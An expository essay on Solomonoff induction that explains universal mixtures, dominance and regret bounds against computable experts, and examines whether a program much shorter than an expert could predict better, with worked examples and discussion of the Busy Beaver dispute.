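# Solomonoff induction and whether short programs can out-predict an expert

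## Universal prediction and the claim about experts

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every possible computer program as a source of forecasts, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages the forecasts. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff first published the idea in 1960. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so researchers use it as an ideal to compare real predictors against.

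Much of the interest in Solomonoff induction comes from a theorem about experts. If a forecaster follows any rule that a computer could follow, the total error of Solomonoff's method exceeds the forecaster's by at most a fixed amount, no matter how much data there is. The theorem does not settle the bolder claim that some program much shorter than a full description of the expert would predict the expert's subject better than the expert does. The two claims are easy to confuse because both compare short programs with a complicated expert.

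### Predictors and log loss

Predicting that 47 follows 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29 is a small case of sequence prediction. The example comes from Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue between a computer scientist and an enthusiast for the theory. The dialogue then turns to a robot with a webcam, whose video frames also form a sequence. Nobody could name the exact pixels of the next frame, so a predictor has to spread probability over the possible frames. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference fits this format. For instance, one can rephrase classification or fitting a numerical relation as continuing a sequence.

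*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as a function that takes any finite string of zeros and ones and returns probabilities for the next bit. One simple predictor always gives zero and one a probability of 1/2 each, as if a fair coin produced the data. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next bit is a one after M ones and N zeros. The probability a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn. For the sequence 00, Laplace's rule gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, while the fair-coin predictor gives 1/4.

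The theory scores forecasts by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, 1 gives zero, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Since logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total log loss on a sequence equals minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. On 00, Laplace's rule loses about 1.58 bits and the fair-coin predictor loses 2. Regret is one predictor's total loss minus another's on the same data, so it is positive when the first predictor did worse. Here, Laplace's rule has a regret of about −0.42 bits relative to the coin.

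In the theory, an expert is also a predictor, represented by a rule that turns the expert's observations so far into probabilities for the next one. How the rule works internally doesn't matter.

### Programs, lengths and weights

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine is one that can run any program. Measuring the length of programs requires fixing a particular universal machine, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on that machine. It can differ greatly from how complicated the object looks. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, which has endless visible detail but low complexity because a very simple equation defines it. For an expert E, K(E) is the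 length of the shortest program that reproduces E's forecasts from E's data.

The universal mixture, M, combines all programs that make forecasts. A program of k bits starts with a weight of about 2 to the power −k, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights must sum to no more than one, but they would exceed that if every string of bits counted as a program. In Arbital's example, the programs "0", "1" and "01" would together weigh 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is already more than one. The usual remedy is to require that no valid program be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding one.

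After each observation, each program's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what happened. This is Bayes's rule, with the starting weights as prior probabilities. The mixture's next forecast is the average of the programs' forecasts, using the new weights.

A mixture of three programs shows the arithmetic. Suppose a 3-bit program on some reference machine, called the coin, always gives probability 1/2 to each possible next bit. A 5-bit program, called the repeater, gives 1/2 to each possible first bit and then 3/4 to a repeat of the previous bit. An 8-bit program, called the alternator, gives probability 1 to the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Their raw weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. The table scales these weights to sum to one and shows how they change after two observations, a 1 and then a 0.

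| | Length | Starting weight | Forecast of 1 for the first bit | Weight after 1 | Forecast of 1 for the second bit | Weight after 1, 0 | Forecast of 1 for the third bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 3 bits | 78.0% | 50% | 76.2% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Repeater | 5 bits | 19.5% | 50% | 19.0% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| Alternator | 8 bits | 2.4% | 100% | 4.8% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Mixture | | | 51.2% | | 52.4% | | 52.5% |

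The alternator has made two perfect forecasts and its weight has roughly quadrupled, but it still has little effect on the average. Over the two observations, the coin has lost 2 bits, the repeater 3, the alternator none, and the mixture about 2.04. Program length and log loss are both measured in bits, so an advantage in one can offset a disadvantage in the other. The alternator is five bits longer than the coin, but if the data keep alternating, the coin will lose one more bit per observation and the alternator none. The two will therefore have equal weight after exactly five observations, and the alternator will lead from the sixth.

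A program is short only relative to a reference machine, and on another machine the alternator could be the shortest of the three programs in the example. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, the length of the translator. Arbital gives the example of a machine designed to favour a bad hypothesis. On it, a one-bit program assigns every bit a 99% probability of being 1, while Laplace's rule takes 200 bits. If the data are half ones and half zeros, the favoured program loses about two bits more per observation than Laplace's rule does, so about 100 observations cancel its advantage in length. The choice of machine is therefore less of a concern for long sequences than for short ones. Sterkenburg stresses that for any particular sequence fixed in advance, one can choose two machines on which its complexities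 differ by as much as one likes.

### Generators and predictors

A program can either predict a sequence or generate it. A predictor reads the past data and returns probabilities, as the three programs in the table do. A generator outputs the sequence itself without reading any data, and it counts as a hypothesis about the sequence as long as its output matches the data so far.

The generator form is older. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) reports that Solomonoff raised the problem of continuing a sequence from its initial segment at Dartmouth. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, wondered whether a machine that produced the segment would give a reasonable continuation if it kept running. The participants did not take the idea further. Solomonoff had attended lectures in Chicago by Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who sought a logic of induction. Solomonoff's 1960 report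 proposed giving a sequence a prior probability of 2 to the power −n, where n is the number of digits in its shortest binary description. His longer treatment, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), offered several models and few rigorous results. One model sets a sequence's prior probability by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine output that sequence.

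The modern definition comes from Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who put the theory on a firm footing around 1970. Levin used machines that read their input from left to right and never erase what they have written. Feed such a universal machine an endless series of fair coin tosses. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the sequence x, or in symbols

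M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every input p that makes the machine output x before any shorter beginning of p has done so, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The mixture's probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

Levin also proved dominance, the property on which most later theorems rest. Dominance means that M gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one component gives it. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived independently at the idea of measuring complexity by program length. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff published first. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes the consequence for statistics, which is that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

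Some inputs make the machine output a few bits and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the two possible continuations of x can add up to less than M(x). An assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. The shortfall bothered Solomonoff, who preferred to rescale the probabilities so that they summed to one. Gács and Vitányi recall that he argued with Levin about this for years. For most purposes, the shortfall makes little difference.

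Generators and predictors lead to the same mixture. For example, a fair-coin predictor with 3 bits of code has weight 2 to the power −3 and gives any particular sequence of n bits a probability of 2 to the power −n. The corresponding generator can be a 3-bit code that tells the machine to copy out whatever input follows. To produce a particular sequence of n bits, the whole input, including the code, must be 3 + n bits long. Its weight is therefore 2 to the power −(3 + n), which equals the predictor's weight times the probability the predictor gives to the sequence. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025) proves the general result. Feeding random bits to a universal machine amounts to drawing a probabilistic law at random, with short laws favoured, and then drawing the data from that law.

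Length comparisons still have to distinguish predictors from generators. The coin predictor stays at 3 bits however many tosses there are, but the generator needs another bit of input for each toss it has to match. In general, a generator's full input is about as long as the matching predictor's code plus that predictor's log loss on the data. A short program that simulates a world is a generator, whereas an expert reads data and issues probabilities. Anyone claiming that the simulation is "shorter than the expert" and "predicts better" must first specify how the simulation's output becomes a forecast of the expert's data, and how many bits that takes.

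### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that, for any computable expert E and any data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds E's by at most a constant of roughly K(E) bits, however long the data. This theorem follows from dominance in a few lines. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the mixture contains "an exact copy of you", which starts with a very low weight because such a complicated program is long. If the copy forecasts well, its weight rises until it makes up for the low start. In Arbital's example, if the instructions that wire an infant's brain amount to 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, the infant can beat the mixture by at most that many bits of log loss over a lifetime of any length.

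The weak claim does not imply that a short program is responsible for the mixture's performance. The mixture may predict about as well as the expert only because it contains the expert, and the theorem would still hold if every program shorter than K(E) were useless on the expert's subject. The mixture itself cannot be the short program, because it is incomputable.

The strong claim is that for a skilled expert E there is a single program q, much shorter than K(E), whose total log loss on E's subject is lower than E's. No comparable theorem supports this claim. The nearest published argument is in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky imagines a program of about 400 bits that simulates a universe in which life evolves and a vast civilisation grows up. By the mathematical definition of complexity, that civilisation has only 400 bits, far fewer than the human who wrote the program.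 Yudkowsky suggests that it would still be a formidable mathematician, and asks whether the simple civilisation or one complex mind picked out from it would be more powerful.

The essay argues against a different claim, that a mind sealed off from the world cannot improve itself, and the ability it discusses is solving mathematical problems. It does not mention log loss or compare the civilisation with an expert forecasting the same data. It does make it plausible that a very short program can be extremely capable, and the strong claim requires at least that.

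If q exists, it comes early in a list of programs ordered by length. There are fewer than 2 to the power 1,001 programs of 1,000 bits or less, so a 1,000-bit program is very near the front of a list that doesn't reach the expert until the programs are 600 million bits long. A program's place in the list is unrelated to how much data it needs before it forecasts well. In the three-program example, the coin comes first and the alternator last, yet the alternator forecasts perfectly from the first bit. A program near the front might need a million observations before its forecasts were any good, and it would still be early in the sense that the strong claim uses.

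Which data the program predicts also matters. For a meteorologist who forecasts rain, the strong claim mainly raises the question of whether a shorter program can give better probabilities for rain. A separate question is whether a program can predict the meteorologist herself, including which forecast she will issue tomorrow or what she will say when it turns out wrong. To do that well, a program has to capture her habits and mistakes along with her knowledge. No program shorter than K(E) can reproduce all of her forecasts in every situation, since K(E) is by definition the length of the shortest program that does. A program that predicts rain need not contain anything about her, but to beat her it must depart from her forecasts on at least some days.

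## How far the universal mixture can fall behind an expert

Under the weak claim, the mixture's regret against a computable expert is at most about K(E) bits on any data. The proof is short, and disagreement about the theorem has mostly been over its scope, in particular whether it holds in a world that no program could simulate.

### The dominance argument

Suppose the expert E has weight 2^(−k) in the mixture, where k is about K(E). Let E(x) and M(x) be the probabilities that the expert and the mixture give to a whole sequence x.

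1. M(x) is a sum with one term for each program. Each term is a weight times a probability, so no term is negative.
2. One of the terms is 2^(−k) E(x). The whole sum cannot be smaller than one of its terms, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) E(x). This is dominance.
3. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality: −log₂ M(x) ≤ k − log₂ E(x).
4. The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and −log₂ E(x) is the expert's. Their difference, the mixture's regret, is therefore at most k bits.

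Sterkenburg gives essentially this proof for any countable pool of predictors with positive weights. The proof assumes nothing about the source or length of x. However, k depends on the reference machine, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a bad enough choice of machine can make the bound arbitrarily large.

In the earlier mixture of a coin, a repeater and an alternator, the alternator's starting weight was 1/41, so the mixture's regret against it cannot exceed log₂ 41, or about 5.36 bits. If the data keep alternating, the alternator loses nothing, while the mixture loses 2.04 bits over the first two observations and 5.31 over the first ten. Its later losses total less than 0.05 bits, because the regret comes from not knowing at the start which program would forecast well.

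### Total error when the data have a computable source

If the data do come from a computable source, dominance also limits how far the mixture's forecasts can stray from the truth. Consider first a source with no randomness, such as a k-bit program that prints the binary digits of π. If the mixture gives probability p to the actual next bit, its error at that step is 1 − p, which is never more than the log loss, ln(1/p). Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses this to show that the total error over an infinite sequence is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 693, so the mixture can give the actual next bit a probability of one half or less at most about 1,386 times.

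For a random source, the mixture is naturally compared with the source's own probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities have a finite expected sum. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the limit as k ln √2, or about 0.35k, plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit source (k = 1,000), the mixture's forecast should miss the true probability by ten percentage points or more at most about 35,000 times. According to Hutter, no other reasonable way of weighting the programs improves such bounds by more than a constant. For most sources, a number of errors proportional to k is unavoidable.

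These limits apply to total error and leave open when the errors occur. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, the mixture assigns a probability of roughly 2^−K(n) to the next bit being a zero, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This probability is below 1/n for most n, but it jumps when n has a short description. If each 1 represents a sunrise, the mixture assigns a higher probability to a missed sunrise on day 2^20 than on a nearby day whose number has no short description.

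The bound on total error can also greatly overstate the errors still to come. Hutter considers a source that keeps repeating one picture with a complexity of a million bits. The bound is then of the order of a million. After the first picture, however, a very short program can describe the rest of the data, and a separate bound on future errors shows that only a few remain.

### A million-bit expert

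Suppose an expert with a 1,000,000-bit program predicts binary data. The mixture's total regret is at most 1,000,000 bits, so after 10 million observations it averages at most 0.1 bit per observation. After only 100,000 observations, the bound is 10 bits per observation. A bound that high is useless, because a forecaster who gives every bit a probability of one half loses 1 bit per observation.

The mixture cannot do that badly, because it also contains the coin-flip predictor, whose program is only a few bits long. The mixture's average loss is therefore never much above 1 bit per observation. Comparing it with the expert is informative only once that gives a lower upper bound than the coin-flip predictor does. The table shows when this happens for an expert who loses half a bit per observation.

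| Observations | Highest possible average regret against the expert | Ceiling on the mixture's average loss, from the expert | Ceiling on the mixture's average loss, from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 bits | 10.5 bits | about 1 bit |
| 1 million | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | about 1 bit |
| 2 million | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | about 1 bit |
| 10 million | 0.1 bits | 0.6 bits | about 1 bit |
| 100 million | 0.01 bits | 0.51 bits | about 1 bit |

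The two ceilings meet at 2 million observations. If the data were harder to predict and the expert lost 0.9 bits per observation, they would meet at 10 million. Reaching 10 million observations would take about 27,000 years when forecasting rain once a day, but ten seconds when predicting each bit of a video feed that delivers a million bits per second.

### Computable experts in incomputable worlds

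The error bounds for computable sources, which show that the mixture's forecasts approach the truth, assume that a program could generate the data, at least with the help of random bits. The regret bound assumes only that a program could compute the expert's forecasts. Sterkenburg calls the first guarantee "reliability" and the second "optimality", and he finds the assumption behind reliability hard to evaluate. He cites a joke by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as Schervish knew, did not share statisticians' computability restrictions.

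Suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number whose digits no program can compute, so no program in the mixture has exactly the right bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which is a short program, still typically falls behind the true probabilities by only about half the logarithm of the number of tosses, or about 10 bits after a million tosses. The mixture loses at most a constant more than Laplace's rule. Hutter makes the same argument for any computable way of averaging over a continuous range of hypotheses, and concludes that the mixture matches or beats every such average up to a constant, even when the source is incomputable.

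The bound only compares the mixture with the expert, so both may predict badly in an incomputable world. The bound fails if the expert is not computable. A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave the example of a person with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program will ever stop. With it, the person could predict every digit of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs stop. The mixture would predict those digits no better than coin tosses, so its regret would grow by about one bit per digit. If the oracle's answers were part of the data instead, programs in the mixture could read them too.

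### The Busy Beaver dispute

In November 2008, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a counterexample to the regret bound in the comments under *Complexity and Intelligence*. The counterexample uses the Busy Beaver numbers, where BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a simple Turing machine with n internal states can take before it halts, starting from a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and the sequence eventually outgrows every computable function. Dai's data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on.

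Dai asked what probability a predictor would give, partway through a long run of ones, to ever seeing another zero. Programs that predict a zero at a definite point lose their weight when that point passes without one, while a short program that predicts ones forever keeps its weight. The mixture's probability of another zero therefore approaches 0 as the runs get longer. A human mathematician who suspected a Busy Beaver pattern would keep the probability above some fixed level.

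Yudkowsky replied that we should ask the mathematician, before each symbol, how likely it is to be a 0. If she is computable, her answers form a computable predictor, which is in the mixture, so dominance applies to it. Dai answered that the mathematician does not reason as the mixture does. When yet another 1 appears, she decides that the next Busy Beaver number is bigger than she expected, rather than becoming less confident in the pattern.

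Both descriptions can be correct because the mathematician can be sure that a zero is coming and still give a tiny probability to its arrival at any particular position. Log loss scores only her forecasts of the next symbol, so her confidence that a zero will eventually come reduces her loss only if it raises the probability she gives to a zero at the position where one appears.

The mixture forecasts Dai's sequence surprisingly well by that standard. Hutter proves that its probability for an unexpected symbol at position n never falls far below 2 to the power −K(n), whatever came before. The fifth zero follows a run of more than 47 million ones, but a short program can find the zero's position by running the record-setting five-state machine, whose rules take only about 46 bits to write down. The mixture therefore loses at most about 46 bits on that zero, plus a constant that depends on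 the reference machine.

The argument resumed the following year in a mailing-list discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, where Dai (2009) objected that Solomonoff's method assumes a computable universe. Yudkowsky answered that the method is meant to match any computable probability distribution one could put over the universe. A person may reason about incomputable things, but if the reasoning itself is computable, the mixture already includes it. Dai agreed that a computable human could not win a prediction game against the mixture, then looked for other games that a human could win.

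Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, stated the result precisely in *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* (2011). A computable human's lead over the mixture in total log score stays below some fixed limit, even in an incomputable universe that favours the human. Slepnev found the proof easy only after establishing that generators and predictors lead to the same mixture.

### Log scores, bets and forced guesses

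Slepnev's follow-up, *Does Solomonoff always win*, compares three games between a computable human and the mixture. In the first, both players state probabilities for the next bit and receive log scores. The regret bound applies directly, so the human's lead never exceeds k bits.

In the second game, both players start with the same sum of money and may bet any part of it on the next bit at even odds. A player who splits all of it between the two outcomes in proportion to their predicted probabilities multiplies it each round by twice the probability given to the actual bit. After n rounds, a player following the mixture has 2^n M(x) times the starting sum, and one following the expert has 2^n E(x) times. By dominance, the player following the expert can end up with at most 2^k times as much money as the one following the mixture. That factor is constant, but for a million-bit expert it has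 about 300,000 digits.

In the third game, which Dai had suggested in 2009, each player must call out 0 or 1 and wins or loses a dollar. The human can beat the mixture by an unlimited amount in this game. If each bit is the opposite of the one the mixture considers more likely, the mixture loses a dollar every round. Of the two simple strategies "always say 0" and "always say 1", at least one is level or ahead at any given time, because one wins a dollar whenever the other loses one.

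The mixture's probabilities remain good on this adversarial sequence even though its guesses are always wrong. It gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per round, while the coin-flip predictor loses exactly one. If the coin-flip predictor's program is 3 bits long, the mixture's total excess loss is at most 3 bits. Each time the mixture gives the actual bit a probability of 40%, it loses about 0.32 bits more than the coin-flip predictor, so this can happen at most nine times. The mixture's forecasts therefore approach fifty-fifty. Under the rules of the third game, however, even a tiny preference for the wrong bit loses a whole dollar.

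Yudkowsky suggested in 2009 that good probabilities should lead to good decisions unless the environment is a superior adversary. Hutter proves a result of this kind for data from a computable source, when each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Someone who acts on the mixture's forecasts has an expected total loss whose square root exceeds that of someone who knows the source by at most √(2k ln 2), apart from a constant, where k is the source's length in bits. If k is 1,000 and someone who knows the source has an expected total loss of a million, acting on the mixture adds at most about 76,000. The result doesn't cover the hostile sequence, because no program can generate it.

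Dai also offered a betting game without an adversary, using the sequence BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on. A bet on 1 always pays 2^−100, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if a zero comes next and nothing otherwise. After the first few zeros, the runs of ones are so long that a human does best to bet on 1 every time. An agent that uses the mixture bets on 0 whenever it gives a zero a probability above 2^−100. It does this at positions with short descriptions, such as twice the previous Busy Beaver number, and keeps losing those bets. As Dai says, its shortfall grows without limit. But fewer than 2^100 positions in each run have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, and each lost bet costs only 2^−100, so the shortfall is only about one unit or less per run, while the winnings from each run become astronomically large. Dai foresaw the objection that such losses become too rare, and suggested a variant whose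 runs grow slowly.

Slepnev was not convinced that hostile cases could be set aside as rare, because calling them rare requires a prior over all possible worlds, including incomputable ones. Dai had argued that no such prior exists. Given any probability distribution and an extremely small probability, "the first object to which this distribution gives less than that probability" is a short description of an object that the distribution treats as wildly improbable. Dai's later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, asked whether a machine that approximated Solomonoff induction would still do as well as any other agent people might build. Dominance answers that question for log scores against computable rivals, but not for agents in general.

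### Experts who answer only some questions

A meteorologist forecasts rain but may have no view on the barometer readings that arrive between forecasts. The proof of the regret bound requires a predictor for the whole sequence, so something else has to forecast the readings. Suppose a predictor F does so, and one k-bit program combines F with the meteorologist's rain forecasts. Rearranging the regret bound gives

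(mixture's loss on rain) − (expert's loss on rain) ≤ k + (F's loss on readings) − (mixture's loss on readings).

If F predicts the barometer by flipping coins while the mixture learns to forecast it, the right-hand side keeps growing. The mixture could then fall further and further behind on rain without violating the bound on its total loss. A better F would prevent this but might need a very long program.

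Bauwens and Kuznetsov study a simpler version in which a computable rule fixes some of the bits and leaves the others free. For example, the second bit of each pair might always copy the first, as in 00110000. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had already shown that the mixture's error on the fixed bits tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, for some choices of the free bits, the errors on the copied bits still add up to infinity, although the sum grows very slowly.

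Raising each error to a power γ greater than 1, for instance squaring it, makes the total finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove an upper bound on this total proportional to k^(2γ) 2^(γk), where k is the length of a program that checks whether a sequence obeys the rule. This bound is exponential in k, and they do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible for rules in general.

There is a proven polynomial limit for classification, where the data alternate between an input and the label that some fixed function assigns to it. If a k-bit program computes the label within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the errors, each raised to the power γ, is at most proportional to k^(1+γ) (log k)^(2γ). With squared errors (γ = 2), going from a 20-bit rule to a 40-bit rule multiplies the general limit by about 18 trillion and the classification limit by about 18.

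Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The classifier is simple, but a program that generated realistic films would be very complex. Solomonoff's original bound includes the complexity of both, so it allows many errors on an easy task. The new bound depends on the classifier and not on the films. Even so, the plain sum of errors can be infinite for a classifier that always answers 0.

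They illustrate this with two people who watch the sun rise every day. One of them also receives a daily message from a black box that has no known connection to the sun. Certain messages could convince that person that the sun will fail to rise some day, although the probability that it fails to rise the next day still tends to zero. The messages would have to be incomputable, and a computable random source would produce such a series with probability zero.

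An online mixture avoids the problem by taking the inputs as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels. For a k-bit classifier, its plain total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are. The same dominance argument limits its regret to about k bits against an expert who gives probabilities for the labels. For the meteorologist, this means treating the barometer readings as given and scoring only the rain forecasts. Bauwens and Kuznetsov caution that the method requires a clear division between inputs and predictions. It does not work if one wants consistent probabilities for several overlapping sets of questions.

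### Matching an expert and beating one

The regret bound never implies that the mixture will beat the expert. Young gives the example of a machine that prints only zeros. When the data are all zeros, the machine has no loss, while the mixture always has some. The mixture also can't beat any other expert who forecasts perfectly, since loss cannot go below zero.

The second step of the dominance proof keeps the expert's term in the sum and drops the others. That term is only a 2^(−k) fraction of the probability the expert assigns to the data. The mixture beats the expert only if the other programs' terms add up to more than the remaining probability, which dominance does not guarantee. Even if they do, the lead might come from a great many programs together, with no single short program ahead of the expert.

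## When a shorter program beats the expert

The strong claim holds for a program q only if q is much shorter than the expert E and more accurate over some stated stretch of data. A program five hundred times shorter than E that forecast worse every day would not satisfy the claim, however much weight the universal mixture gave it.

If some q meets both requirements, the mixture will eventually beat the expert too. Suppose q is 2,000 bits long and keeps losing 0.05 bits less per observation than E. After 40,000 observations, q's total loss is 2,000 bits lower than E's. By the regret bound, the mixture's total loss exceeds q's by at most about 2,000 bits, so after that point it is lower than E's, even if E's own program is a million bits long.

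### The log-odds between two programs

Write |q| and |E| for the lengths of the two programs, so that their starting weights are 2^(−|q|) and 2^(−|E|). After the data x, the ratio of their weights follows from Bayes's rule:

weight of q / weight of E = 2^(−|q|) q(x) / (2^(−|E|) E(x)).

Taking base-2 logarithms turns this into a sum, where L stands for total log loss on x:

log-odds of q against E = (|E| − |q|) + (L(E) − L(q)).

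The first bracket is the head start that q gets from being shorter, and it never changes. The second is q's lead in accuracy, which is negative if q has forecast worse. The program with the lower sum of length and loss has more weight.

When two programs have both reproduced the data exactly, the second bracket is zero and only their lengths determine their relative weights. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), programs that output the data exactly but are at least k bits longer than the shortest such program have a combined share of the weight no greater than a constant times 2^(−k). For k = 20, that is about a millionth times the constant. One of these longer programs may still predict the next observation correctly when the shortest does not.

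### More weight with worse forecasts

Suppose the short program q is 2,000 bits long, the expert E is 1,000,000 bits long, and E predicts better by 0.05 bits per observation. The table shows how the log-odds change as the data accumulate.

| Observations | q's head start from length | E's lead in log loss | Log-odds of q against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998,000 bits | 0 | +998,000 |
| 1 million | 998,000 bits | 50,000 bits | +948,000 |
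| 10 million | 998,000 bits | 500,000 bits | +498,000 |
| 19.96 million | 998,000 bits | 998,000 bits | 0 |
| 30 million | 998,000 bits | 1,500,000 bits | −502,000 |

The shorter program, q, keeps more weight than the expert, E, for 19.96 million observations, or about 55,000 years at one forecast a day, although it predicts worse throughout. Over the 400 observations centered on the tie, the ratio of their weights goes from about 1,000 to 1 in favor of q to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of E. A mixture of only these two programs would therefore give almost exactly q's forecasts for nearly all of that time. The universal mixture could predict better than q, but only if other programs in it do.

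Weight can also lag behind accuracy when neither program is long. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compares two simple models on the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One predicts each character from the character before it, the other from the two characters before it. The two-character model has many more probabilities to learn, so it does worse for about the first 100,000 characters and falls about 40,000 bits behind. It does better after that, but a Bayesian average of the models keeps most of its weight on the one-character model until about character 310,000, when the two-character model has made up its deficit. Over those 210,000 characters, the average loses about 0.19 bits per character relative to the two-character model.

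As a remedy, van Erven and colleagues propose averaging over schedules for switching between models, such as "use the one-character model for 100,000 characters, then the other". Their method starts to predict like the two-character model almost as soon as that model becomes the better one. The universal mixture already contains such schedules, and when both models are short, the schedules are short programs too. A schedule that switches from q to E gains nothing, because it has to include E's code, which adds the full million bits to its length.

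### Skill, facts and errors

Whether any short program can be more accurate than an expert depends on what the expert's million bits encode. A meteorologist's program might contain general skill, such as methods for working out how clouds develop. It also contains memorised facts, such as the height of each hill in her region and the rainfall records of its towns. The rest is mistaken habits that raise her log loss. Real brains do not store these separately, but the division shows where a shorter program could do better.

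An expert's errors are the easiest part of her forecasts to improve on. Suppose the meteorologist says 90% on days when it rains 70% of the time. Her average loss on those days is about 1.10 bits, while a forecast of 70% would average 0.88. A program that runs hers and changes every 90% to 70% would beat her, but it is longer than hers, so it does not support the strong claim. A shorter program would have to leave out the code that produces the error instead of adding code to correct it.

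Skill can also take up more code than necessary. A table of sunrise times for the next century fills a book, but a short program can compute it from the Earth's orbit and a few numbers. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the same idea to the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. They suggest that perhaps even Plato could have discovered it with unlimited computation to search for good predictors. But no amount of computation would have given him the readings of modern telescopes or the later course of politics and fashion. They leave open how much of the transformer's design is itself a historical accident.

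Facts of that second kind set a firm limit. Let f be a string of facts that appears in the data, and let L(q) be q's log loss on it. As with the predictors and generators compared earlier, q's code and about L(q) further bits are enough to describe f completely, and no description can be shorter than K(f). So, apart from a small constant,

|q| + L(q) ≥ K(f).

If f has a complexity of 500,000 bits, a 2,000-bit program q must lose at least about 498,000 bits on it the first time it appears. An expert who has memorised f loses almost nothing. Once f is part of the past data, q can look it up, so it takes this loss only once. If q then gains 0.05 bits per observation on the expert through better skill, it needs about 9.96 million more observations to catch up.

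Generating every possible string of facts does not avoid the limit. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. A short program can print the whole library, but directions for finding a particular book are as long as the book's text.

They also prove a version of the regret bound that counts only the useful part of an expert's program. Suppose the programs in the mixture can read some background information b, and let I be the number of bits by which the mixture's loss on the data would fall if they could also read E's code. The mixture's regret against E is then at most I plus a constant that depends only on the reference machine. This is because, with E's code available, one short program can run it, so the mixture loses at most a constant more than E. Without the code, the mixture's loss is I bits higher than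 it would be with the code, by the definition of I.

Errors and irrelevant facts lengthen E's program without increasing I. If 400,000 bits of a million-bit expert are irrelevant to the data, the bound falls to about 600,000 bits. An expert's program could even include an endless list of coin tosses unrelated to the data. The older bound would then be useless because the program is infinitely long, but I may still be small.

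A sharper form of the theorem subtracts from the bound any information about the data that b contains and E lacks. If b includes satellite images that the meteorologist has never seen, the bound can become negative, and the mixture is then certain to beat her. The mixture would win because it has more information, which is a different advantage from the one in the strong claim.

### Giving both sides the same training data

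The comparison above penalizes the program for starting with no data, while the expert has already learned from data D. We can instead give the program D too, and score both only on the forecasts that come afterwards.

This changes both brackets of the log-odds. The relevant length for E is now K(E | D), the length of the shortest program that produces E from D. Facts in D no longer add to this length, because the program can copy them. Suppose this reduces E from 1,000,000 bits to 50,000, while q stays at 2,000. The head start of q falls from 998,000 bits to 48,000. If E still predicted better by 0.05 bits per observation, it would overtake q in weight after 960,000 observations instead of 19.96 million.

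However, the accuracy gap is unlikely to stay at 0.05 bits, since q can now look up the facts too. If E's advantage came entirely from memorised facts, that advantage disappears, and whichever of the two draws better conclusions from D will forecast better. The strong claim is more plausible in this form, but also more modest, because the short program is given the expert's knowledge and has to replace only her way of learning.

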